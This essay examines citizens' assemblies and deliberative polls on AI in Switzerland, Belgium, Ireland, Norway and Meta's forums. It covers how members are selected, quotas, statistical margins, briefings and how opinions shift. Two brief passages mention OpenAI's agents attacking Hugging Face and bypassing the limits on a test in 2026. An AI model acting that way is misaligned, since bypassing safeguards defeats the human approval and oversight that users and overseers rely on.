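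Petit and Oleart (2026) sat in on every session of the Commission's panel and a Belgian panel on AI, and they criticise both in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. By "citizenwashing" they mean involving citizens to make a policy look democratic without seriously considering their views. Belgium's foreign ministry held the AI panel over three weekends in early 2024, while the country chaired the Council of the European Union. The ministry asked 60 citizens how they viewed AI's further development in Europe, including its risks and opportunities, and what European politicians and companies should focus on for the next five years.

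Petit and Oleart object that these questions treated the development of AI as inevitable. That goes a little too far, since the panel could have answered the first question by asking for a slowdown. But few participants are likely to challenge the premise of a question the organisers set, so organisers should make it easy to do so. An assembly on advanced AI that starts from "How can companies safely train more capable systems?" will probably discuss safety measures. If the question is "Under what conditions, if any, should companies be allowed to train more capable systems?", members can also answer that companies shouldn't be allowed to.

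The Swiss members chose their own issues, which gave them more control. But they had only four days to cover all of AI, and they did not settle on their five main issues until the third day.

### From letters to volunteers

The organisers of a citizens' forum cannot compel people to take part, so they usually invite a large random sample of the public and draw the members from those who volunteer. For one forum, the Swiss Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the invitation letter asked people to fill in a short survey on AI and say whether they could spare four days. The Belgian figures come from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

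| | Switzerland | Belgium | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 7,000 letters | 16,200 letters | Open call |
| Replies | 734 completed surveys | 1,170 registrations | Over 500 expressions of interest |
| People available for selection | 177 | 1,170 | 371 applicants |
| Members chosen | 40 | 60 | 24 |

Only 2.5% of the people who received a letter in Switzerland volunteered, and 7.2% in Belgium. Self-selection probably played an even larger part in Ireland, because people first had to hear about the jury and then care enough to fill in a form. Any adult resident could apply, the broadcaster RTÉ reported, and IPPOSI drew the 24 jurors at random from the applicants, using census data to get a mix of ages, regions, education levels and so on.

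Practical help makes it easier for people to accept an invitation. The Belgian organisers paid each member €320, arranged child care and offered hotel rooms to people who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels. They also sent half the invitation letters to less well-off people, who tend to volunteer less. Even so, people who had left education by the end of lower secondary school filled 10 of the 60 places, short of the 13 needed to meet the 22% target.

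### How quotas work

Quotas set how many members must come from each group. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40–44 Democrats, 40–44 Republicans and 12–20 undecided voters. Organisers use ranges because they must meet quotas for age, sex, education and other traits at the same time, and they might not be able to reach exact numbers with the volunteers they have.

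In a hypothetical town, 40% of adults have a degree, and half of graduates and half of non-graduates are worried about AI. Organisers send 1,000 letters to fill 30 places. Graduates accept twice as often as non-graduates, and worried people accept twice as often as others.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Volunteers who are worried about AI | 24 | 18 | 42 |
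| Other volunteers | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Places under the quota | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Worried members, on average | 8 | 12 | 20 |

A simple draw from the 63 volunteers would give graduates about 17 of the 30 places. The quota gives them 12, in proportion to their share of the town's population. With the quota, graduates and non-graduates who received a letter also had the same average chance of a place, 3%.

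About 20 of the 30 members will be worried about AI, compared with half the town. The quota corrected the bias in education but not the bias in worry, because worried people volunteered more often in both education groups. A newspaper that checked only the members' ages and qualifications would miss this bias.

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) offer a partial remedy in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. They estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation, given traits such as age and education, and favour the kinds of people who rarely accept. This evens out people's chances of being selected across many combinations of traits, but organisers can only use traits for which they have figures on both the volunteers and the public.

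Quotas also give people a reason to lie. Two thirds of the non-graduates who volunteered in the example get a place, but only a third of the graduates do, so a graduate could roughly double her chances by hiding her degree. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) is one attempt to design lotteries that reward such lies less. It also describes the pool of volunteers as "typically very skewed compared to the population".

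### Who took part in the Swiss assembly

EPFL's report is unusually open about this skew, comparing everyone who answered the survey with the people who volunteered and the 40 who took part.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left-wing (0–3 on a scale of 0–10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Right-wing (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
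| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The weighted draw more than corrected the surplus of graduates. It did less to correct the shortage of people on the political right, who made up three of the 37 members who gave their political position. These figures also do not capture earlier self-selection, because nine in ten people who received the letter did not complete the survey. The organisers suspect that some of them felt they knew too little about AI.

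The assembly had quotas for political position but none for attitudes to AI. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. In one of its surveys, 1,151 people chose which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better in a climate assembly. When they could not see the candidates' politics, they cared most about how concerned each candidate was about climate change. The researchers also simulated different quotas and found that adding one for party affiliation did little to make an assembly's mix of climate concern match the public's.

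The same may be true of AI, on which opinion does not divide neatly between left and right. The Swiss organisers could have tried a quota for attitudes, since their survey had asked every volunteer how they felt about AI. But they would have needed a reliable measure of attitudes in the whole population, which a survey with a 10% response rate does not provide.

Dropouts can change the balance again before the first session. Assos and colleagues examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities and people with the least education or with insecure housing dropped out more often. Organisers therefore keep alternates. The researchers use past dropout rates to choose alternates who resemble the people most likely to leave, and in their tests this restored the balance better than the usual methods. Belgium's forum lost only three of its 60 members,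 perhaps because of the fee and the child care.

### Why an assembly's vote is not a poll

Suppose that 24 of 40 members vote to forbid a training run. It is tempting to conclude that 60% of the public would do the same after hearing the evidence. But even in a perfectly random sample of n people, the margin of error (at the usual 95% level, for opinions split fairly evenly) is about

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

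| Number of people | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 points |
| 40 | ±15 points |
| 60 | ±13 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |

If 60% of a random group of 40 people vote for a proposal, public support could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, so the vote does not show which side has a majority. With 500 people, the range would be about 56% to 64%. A unanimous vote is more informative, even in a small group. If 7% of the public disagreed with a proposal, 40 randomly chosen people would all support it only about one time in 20.

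A larger assembly would not correct for self-selection. In the imaginary town, 500 members chosen in the same way would give a precise estimate that two thirds of people were worried, when only half were. The Belgian organisers also reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, because the youngest had just gained the right to vote in European elections. This was reasonable for a discussion about the future, but it meant the panel's votes were not an estimate of Belgian opinion.

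Discussion adds another source of variation. Poll respondents answer separately, but in an assembly one persuasive person can win over a whole table, so another 40 equally typical people might have reached a different conclusion. Organisers could measure this variation by running several assemblies at once with the same question and briefing. When there is only one assembly, the reasons members give are more useful than the percentage who voted for each proposal.

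### Briefings and experts

Members need enough information to question the experts, and the organisers normally decide what information they get. The Irish jurors received preparatory materials, then heard and could cross-examine experts in six online sessions. An independent panel oversaw the process. The Wheel's *IPPOSI launches call for jurors to join its third Citizens' Jury* describes the panel's members as specialists in public participation, patient advocacy, health policy, medicine, research and AI.

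At the start, the Belgian organisers showed the members 15 demonstrations of AI and invited questions instead of giving a written briefing. They argued that a formal presentation would have imposed a framework on the discussion. Petit and Oleart reply that the members lacked a shared understanding of what AI was. The critics have the better argument, because people who get no briefing still bring ideas from elsewhere. Some of the members' ideas probably came from the demonstrations and from a list of suggested books and films, which included *Black Mirror*, *2001* and a book by the president of Microsoft.

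More than 40 experts took part in the Belgian panel, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart note that trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. They report that the organisers changed the line-up for the last weekend because members had seemed too critical of AI. An oversight committee should question a change like that. The Belgian committee had seven members, including one from Microsoft, and its duties included promoting the panel as well as overseeing it.

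In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé, who co-directs EPFL's AI Center, gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. He covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Members also heard from Olga Baranova of CH++, an association concerned with technology and public policy, and from two members of parliament, a centrist and a Green. A conservative politician or an outspoken critic of AI research might have raised different questions. In Denmark's consensus conferences, the lay panel helped choose the experts, which gave members a simple way to fill such gaps.

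At the end of the forum, 39 of the Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. This is good evidence that they felt fairly treated, but members who never learned of a serious objection would have no reason to mark the organisers down for leaving it out.

### Small groups

Most of the discussion takes place in groups of perhaps five to ten, because many people who would never speak in front of 40 strangers will speak in a small group. Facilitators have the most control in these groups, where they decide who speaks next, when to move on and what to write on the board. A bad facilitator can let a confident graduate dominate, which is the inequality Sanders warned about, or quietly drop a point that doesn't fit the programme.

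The Swiss members first agreed on rules about listening and sharing speaking time. On the second day they did an exercise called the "power walk", meant to make them aware of who might talk too much and who might hold back. The Belgian members rotated between groups, and everyone could speak their own language.

Petit and Oleart give an example of heavy-handed moderation from one of the Belgian plenary sessions. When a member pointed out that Ukraine kept coming up in a discussion of AI in war but Israel's use of AI against Palestinians did not, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else. The member's example was relevant, though this was a single incident and moderators sometimes have to cut people off.

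Recordings would let outsiders check how facilitators behave, although some members might speak less freely if they were recorded. The Belgian organisers recorded some discussions to see whether AI could summarise them. Laptops in the middle of the table often picked up too little, but individual microphones worked well. The organisers found that the AI summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes. Petit and Oleart, however, call the test unsuccessful.

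### Drafting, voting and reporting

On the third day, the Swiss members split into five groups, one for each issue, so a typical proposal began in a group of about eight people. The whole assembly then debated the proposals, voted where it had to choose between them, and watched staff edit the text on a large screen. The approved proposals include a new federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. EPFL printed the exact wording members approved but no vote counts, so readers cannot tell whether 39 members supported the tax or only 21.

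The Irish jurors voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three, which means 20 of the 24 jurors if everyone voted. This rule selects proposals that few people strongly oppose, so one could pass without anyone liking it. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported 25 recommendations, including strong legislation. The jury also produced a minority report, according to *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), a post by one juror's employer, iheed.

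The Belgian panel voted on nine "key messages" and approved them almost unanimously. Its report gives the reasons for the few abstentions and votes against. Some members said they knew too little about economics to support the message on it, and one objected to making polluters pay because this would mainly punish research. These explanations take up less than a page, and a minister can see from them where members had reservations.

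Organisers have the most freedom when they write the recommendations themselves, as in Edinburgh. On 26 March 2026, the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people for a day of discussions at 13 tables. Its report, *Governing the Future* (2026), presents 16 recommendations "shaped by" the discussions and states that they are not a verbatim record. One is to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI with the university as its partner. Another is to provide long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. One of the Swiss proposals is also for lasting funding, in this case for AI research, with EPFL named as an example.

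None of this proves that either university influenced the result. The Swiss survey found that 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies, so members may have wanted to fund universities anyway. But a host with no stake in the answer would have avoided doubts about its influence.

### Choosing a format

The Edinburgh event was a "stakeholder assembly". According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, while a citizens' assembly selects members of the public at random. Stakeholders know a lot about how AI works in a hospital or a council office, but this gives them no special claim to decide how much danger other people should accept.

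The table compares the main formats. The sizes and times are typical rather than fixed.

| Format | People | Time | Output | Use for uncertain, long-range questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 40–150 | Four days or more, spread over weeks | Recommendations with reasons | Well suited, since members can revise their views as they learn |
| Citizens' jury | 12–30 | Several days | Verdict on a narrow question | Good for a specific decision, but may miss minority views |
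| Deliberative poll | Several hundred | One to three days | Opinions before and after | Good for comparing set options, poor for inventing new ones |
| Consensus conference | 10–25 | Two weekends of preparation and a public conference | Report by the lay panel | Good for exposing disagreements among experts |
| Town hall | Whoever comes | An evening | Questions and comments | Poor, with little time to learn and heavy self-selection |
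| Stakeholder assembly | About 100 | One day | Practical recommendations | Useful for spotting practical problems, weak on acceptable risk |

Cambridge tried two of these approaches in 1976. It held public hearings that were close to a town hall and set up a review board that worked much like a jury. A jury need not be very expensive. Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system* records a grant of €59,976 for the Irish jury, or about €2,500 per juror, though IPPOSI may have had other funds.

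Combining formats would make sense for advanced AI. An assembly of 100 people could spend several weekends working out what a company must prove before it trains a dangerous system. Researchers could then put the three or four most promising rules to a deliberative poll of 500 people, which would give a much better idea of how many informed citizens would support each one.

### Choosing experts who disagree

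In most forums, organisers can invite speakers who represent the main body of expert opinion and add a critic or two, but no such main body exists on existential risk from AI. If organisers invite one optimist and one pessimist, members may assume that experts divide evenly between the extremes or that the truth lies halfway between them.

The December 2024 survey of AI researchers is a better starting point for choosing speakers, despite its low response rate. Organisers could sort the respondents' estimates of the risk from lowest to highest, divide the list into four equal groups, and invite one speaker whose estimate falls within each group. They could also tell members how many of the surveyed researchers hold each kind of view. At least one speaker should also be free to criticise the question itself, as Khlaaf does.

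The speakers should spend most of their time on the points that divide them. The forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 could summarise each other's views accurately by the end, and an assembly could ask its experts to summarise their opponents' views too. Members would then hear the best version of each argument, and anyone who misrepresented an opponent could be corrected immediately.

### Briefings that go out of date

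The Belgian panel's first and last weekends were eight weeks apart. If a panel of the same length had opened on 4 July 2026, its members would have read a briefing written before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they would have voted after the attack. The organisers would have had to decide, probably in a hurry, who should explain the attack to the members.

The Belgian organisers expected technical details to go out of date quickly, so they asked for a broad "vision" instead of specific recommendations. The resulting messages, such as "AI must help people without replacing them", will last, but partly because they are vague, and they give officials little to act on.

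Members can make their advice conditional, so that it is specific without being tied to a particular model. For example, they might recommend that a company stop training whenever independent evaluators find that a model hides what it is doing. Organisers can also put a date on the briefing, keep the arguments separate from the latest facts, and begin the last weekend with an update that speakers from each side have checked. A standing assembly could review its advice every year, though its members would need to rotate so that they don't become insiders.

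### Imagining what has never happened

People can draw on their own experience of hospitals when they discuss hospital software, but they have to imagine a system more capable than any human expert. Organisers can easily imagine too much of it for them or give them too little information. At the Commission's panel on virtual worlds, members cut up magazines to make collages of good and bad futures in 2050. Petit and Oleart report that members made the collages before they had learned much about the technology, and then based their recommendations on them. In the final working session, one member still had to ask what the metaverse was.

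Members of an assembly on advanced AI would do better with three or four written scenarios by specialists who disagree. In one, progress might stall for a decade. In another, AI might automate most research by 2030 and remain under control, and in a third it might escape control. Each author should state which assumptions matter most and what evidence would show the scenario was coming true. Members could then look for rules they would want in every scenario, and debate those that would help in one scenario but do harm in another.

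Without such material, a forum may focus on more familiar problems. In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% name preventing uncontrolled AI as a political priority. In their preamble, the members ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, but none of the proposals deals directly with losing control of AI. Perhaps members thought it less urgent than jobs and copyright, or beyond the power of Swiss politicians. The introductory talk may also have played a part, as the report's summary of it does not mention the subject.

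## How deliberation changes opinions about AI

Participants in deliberative polls on AI usually become somewhat more favourable to the uses of AI they discuss, especially when a proposal includes safeguards such as consent. In a Norwegian experiment, a briefing and a five-hour event raised support by almost a point on a seven-point scale. But the polls have dealt with chatbots, AI agents, and decisions by public offices and businesses. None seems to have covered human extinction or losing control of advanced AI, and nobody seems to have checked months later whether the changes lasted.

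James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. According to the website Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin or his lab was involved in all the AI polls in this table.

| Date | Place | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and September 2022 | Norway | 118 | 89 |
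| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 |
| October 2025 | United States | 202 | 273 |
| October 2025 | Colorado | 52 | 67 |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Not given |

### How a deliberative poll measures change

Opinions can change between two surveys even if nobody holds a forum. People follow the news, and the first survey may itself set them thinking. Researchers therefore survey a control group at the same two times and subtract its change:

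effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose a poll asks how strongly people support letting hospitals use AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first, from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 |
| Control group | 5.1 | 5.5 | +0.4 |
| Effect | | | +0.8 |

An organiser who reported only the participants' rise of 1.2 would overstate the effect by half.

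The two groups can start with different opinions, but the calculation assumes that the participants would also have moved by 0.4 if they had stayed at home. If they follow AI news more closely than the controls and would have moved by 0.7 anyway, the true effect is only 0.5. Researchers can prevent such differences by choosing at random whom to invite, but the differences may return if many of those invited don't turn up.

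The result also depends on what the control group does. If its members only fill in surveys, the measured effect includes everything about the event, from the briefing to the pleasure of being listened to. If they spend the same day discussing something else, researchers can be more confident that discussing AI caused the change in opinion.

### Norway: refugees, sick leave and parole

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 207 people recruited from a random sample of about 24,000 Norwegian residents. Of the 207, 118 discussed AI, while a control group of 89 discussed carbon capture and storage. Both groups had volunteered for a day of discussion and received a briefing, so neither volunteering nor being briefed can explain why their opinions of AI came to differ.

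The AI group considered three decisions that Norwegian officials were making without AI: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. Participants talked in small groups, voted on questions for a panel of experts, heard the answers, and then repeated this with new points to discuss. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* adds that the event took five hours online and ended with the same survey they had filled in beforehand.

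The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), where 4 is neutral.

| Use of AI | Participants | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
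| Granting parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

The researchers' own statistical model gives slightly larger effects, between 0.85 and 1.00, all far too large to be due to chance. (The labels on its refugee and parole columns appear to be swapped.) These are big changes for one day, but people ended up only mildly supportive. The average moved from roughly neutral to "support somewhat" on refugees and sick leave, and from slightly against to slightly in favour on parole.

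Participants also rated their own knowledge higher after the deliberation. On a five-point scale, and after subtracting the control group's change, their rating rose by 0.38 for AI, 0.52 for how the authorities settle refugees and 0.48 for how they choose people on sick leave. Before the deliberation, the answers on AI ranged from "very good knowledge" to "no knowledge at all", but afterwards nobody chose either extreme.

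Self-ratings are weak evidence of learning, because confidence had little to do with quiz scores at Rutgers. The participants were also better educated than other Norwegians (61% had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample). They deliberated in summer and autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and people who have since spent years using chatbots may have opinions that are harder to change.

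### Meta's forums of 2023 and 2024

On a weekend in October 2023, Meta and Stanford's lab asked people in four countries how AI chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants received arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed them by video in groups of about ten, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. An automated moderator managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had not spoken. The control group only answered the two surveys.

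The clearest result was about consent. The table shows the effects, on a 0-to-10 scale, for two versions of a proposal to let chatbots use a person's past conversations. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
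| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |

Deliberation made people more favourable to the version with safeguards and less favourable to the version without them. They had learned to distinguish between the two, so it would be incomplete to say only that they "became more positive about AI".

The researchers compared opinions on 36 proposals in each of the four countries and found 30 significant effects out of a possible 144. Chance would produce about seven, so deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but most comparisons showed no detectable effect. Chang and colleagues rightly point out that finding an opinion unchanged after a weekend of counterarguments is also a result.

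Low turnout was a weakness. Only 39% of those invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, which took much less effort. The people who gave up a weekend were probably more interested in the subject. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated.

Those early differences cast doubt on some of the German results. Five of the eight significant effects in Germany were on proposals where the groups had started apart, and in all five the gap shrank. A gap that is partly due to chance tends to shrink in the next survey anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, German participants began 0.7 points below the control group on whether chatbots should rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information, and the effect of deliberation was apparently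 +1.0. Some of that effect was probably regression to the mean. Regression to the mean cannot explain Brazil's fall of 1.15, because the Brazilian participants started below the control group and then fell further below it.

Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share who said it had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, for instance from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points. Chang and colleagues report no control group figures for either question, so it is impossible to say how much of either rise came from the forum. They attribute the rise in chatbot use to the deliberations, but some people would surely have tried a chatbot that autumn anyway.

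In *Navigating the Future of AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the results, Alice Siu says the shift toward a more positive view was especially notable among people unfamiliar with AI, and that it "underscores the value of informed discussion". The shift doesn't show this, because people can become more positive without becoming better informed. Better evidence of learning is that more participants in every country agreed that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. So participants learned about a fault in chatbots and still became a little more positive about AI.

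Meta's next forum on AI, held in October 2024 in five countries outside Europe and the Americas, was about AI agents. The control group had 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes the results for 19 proposals. Participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, and were less comfortable with an agent that completed tasks without showing them what it was doing. In several countries, they also became much more positive about AI's benefits. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still struggled with technical ones, such as why chatbots make things up.

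In the 2023 forum, agreement that AI chatbots would make people feel less lonely rose in every country, though only slightly in Brazil. In the 2024 forum, support for a similar statement fell. The forums involved different countries and briefings, so we can't tell why opinion moved in opposite directions, but the difference is a good reason not to expect deliberation to push opinion on AI in one direction.

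### The polls of 2025

In October 2025, Stanford held a national poll on Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates software that helps make decisions about people. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed work, health care, housing, consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such software. The page describes the poll's design but not its results, which are left to a separate report.

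A finding that Coloradans "did not change their minds" could just mean that the sample was too small to show a change. In the American part of Meta's 2023 forum, with 393 participants and about 240 controls, most effects had to reach about half a point out of ten to be distinguishable from chance. With Colorado's 52 participants and 67 controls, the threshold would be about 1.1 points, and only one of the 144 effects in 2023 was that large. The national sample, with 202 participants and 273 controls, could detect effects of a little under 0.6 points.

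The following month, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives a similar account. Both describe the findings without before-and-after figures or a control group, so readers cannot tell which of these opinions participants already held before they deliberated.

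Participants' openness to riskier uses also depends on the safeguard working. Someone who would let an agent manage her savings as long as she approves each payment assumes that the agent can't bypass her approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed the limits on a test, and participants who knew about that might answer differently. Stanford's next forum on AI agents, planned for later in 2026 with more companies, could show whether they do, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

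Meta and Stanford have also held forums on devices such as AI glasses, with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

### Opinion mixing

Averages can hide many individual changes of opinion, just as the totals from the Munk debate could not show how many people switched sides in each direction.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure this hidden change, which they call opinion mixing. They rank people by how strongly they support a proposal and check how well the ranking survives the event. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of people:

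τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

It is 1 if the order stays exactly the same, −1 if it is completely reversed, and about 0 if the second ranking has nothing to do with the first. Three people make three pairs:

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | |
| After, if everyone moves up | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
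| After, if A and B swap | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | ⅓ |
| After, if A and C swap | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

In the second row, everyone is two points more supportive, but the differences between them are unchanged. In the last row, the average and the spread are the same as at the start, but the strongest supporter and the strongest opponent have changed places.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to Meta's 2023 forum and to a much larger 2022 forum on bullying and safety in virtual worlds.

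| | 2022 forum | 2023 forum (AI chatbots) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| Control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median τ, participants | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ, control group | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which participants had the lower τ | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |

Deliberation therefore mixed opinions slightly on nearly every question. A τ of 0.385 means that about 31% of pairs in the 2023 control group changed order between the surveys (after the researchers broke ties at random), and a τ of 0.327 means that about 34% of the participants' pairs did. The forum added about three percentage points. Most of the reshuffling happened without any deliberation, presumably because people answer the same question a little differently each time.

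Goyal and colleagues suggest that mixing may be a sign of people reconsidering their views, rather than all drifting the same way or settling on the middle. But persuasive but bad arguments, or careless answers at the end of a tiring weekend, would also change the order. The fall in the share of people with no opinion is a more direct sign that participants had thought about the questions. In 2023 that share fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly moved in the control group (8.3% to 8.2%).

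The spread of opinions among the 2023 participants also narrowed on 40 of the 44 questions, by 9.3% at the median, compared with 5.8% in the control group. But in the 2022 forum, the spread widened on 28 of 71 questions among participants, compared with only two in the control group. Deliberation can evidently increase disagreement as well as reduce it, so organisers shouldn't promise sponsors a consensus.

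Goyal and colleagues studied what changes people's opinions using a third event, on political reform and climate policy, held at American colleges and universities in 2021. They used a language model to classify 6,232 statements by 617 participants. Opinion moved towards a proposal in groups where more speakers supported it, even among people who hadn't spoken about it themselves. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons for their support, but whether they said anything new made no clear difference.

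The language model scored whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid personal story could score well without being a sound argument. The result therefore doesn't show that good reasons prevailed. The researchers also had no control group for this event, and they say that the links may not be causal.

### Why support for AI often rises

Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI, but that it is unclear how much this effect varies between groups. The increase in optimism could have several causes, each with different implications for policy.

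Arnesen and colleagues favour knowledge as the explanation for why opinions change. In their experiment, people learned more about how AI might be used and became more supportive of it. The project behind the study, described in fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, has also found links between knowledge and support outside the experiment. Norwegians' knowledge of AI and their support for it have both risen since 2018. Public administrators say they know more about AI than other citizens do and are the keenest on using it to settle refugees, though this may also be because they hope it will save them work.

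But the experiment can't show that knowledge caused the support, because the same day of reading, talking and listening to experts raised both. It's also unclear which knowledge would have mattered. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge rose more for how officials place refugees than for AI. Perhaps they had imagined a careful personal process, learned how officials really do it, and decided that a computer was unlikely to do worse. Their support would then reflect their view of Norwegian bureaucracy as much as their view of AI.

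The choice of which AI uses to ask about probably affects the results a lot. The Norwegian questions were about whether the authorities should "open up" the use of AI for particular tasks, which is a modest step. Most of Meta's questions were about how chatbots should behave, so participants considered how to improve chatbots but could not vote to abolish them. The more safeguards the organisers write into the proposals, the more support they are likely to record. A poll made up entirely of proposals with conditions like "even if the user is not informed" might have led to the conclusion that deliberation turns people against AI.

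The briefing's influence is harder to judge. An advisory committee checked the materials for Meta's 2023 forum, and the reviewers for the 2025 forum on AI agents included nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. This makes crude bias unlikely. But a briefing can give accurate arguments on both sides and still lead people to think mainly about convenience and privacy. At Harvard, an hour about extinction left people more worried. Organisers could test the briefing's influence by asking two rival groups of specialists to write one each, then randomly assigning participants to read one or the other. If opinions changed in the same way after either version, the briefing would not be the explanation. None of the AI polls seems to have tried this.

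The setting may also affect opinions about AI. Stanford's online platform uses automated moderation, so participants spend hours watching software run a discussion fairly well. This could explain some of the change in Meta's forums, where the control group stayed at home, but it can't explain the Norwegian result, because the people in Norway who discussed carbon capture had a similar day.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to a notice of a paper by Malkin and Alnemr. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum. The companies behind the forum on AI agents sought feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. An agenda set this way is less likely to include questions that the industry would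 rather avoid.

Sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, because the Research Council of Norway paid for the Norwegian study and support for AI rose there too. It rose by about 15% of the length of the scale, compared with 4% to 7% for most of the significant effects in Meta's 2023 forum, though the comparison is rough because the questions were quite different. The Norwegian study was also not entirely independent of the others, since Fishkin and Siu co-wrote it and it used Stanford's platform. A team with no connection to the lab should repeat the experiment.

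A sponsor also has some influence over what people hear about the results. In *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta interprets the results as broad support for a vision of personalised AI, within limits. Stanford's researchers emphasise the participants' wish for transparency and control more. Both interpretations fit the results, but a politician who saw only Meta's might think that people had approved the company's plans.

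### How long the changes last

The Norwegian participants answered the second survey at the end of the same event, when the arguments were fresh and they had just spent hours with other people who were changing their minds. Meta's forums also compared one survey before the event with one after it. Without a later survey, nobody can tell how long the effects lasted.

Some evidence comes from an event on other subjects, America in One Room, where Stanford's lab and its partners brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. A year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and whether they voted. But people have had decades to form views on immigration and less time to form views on AI, so their opinions on AI may change more easily in a weekend and may change back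 just as easily.

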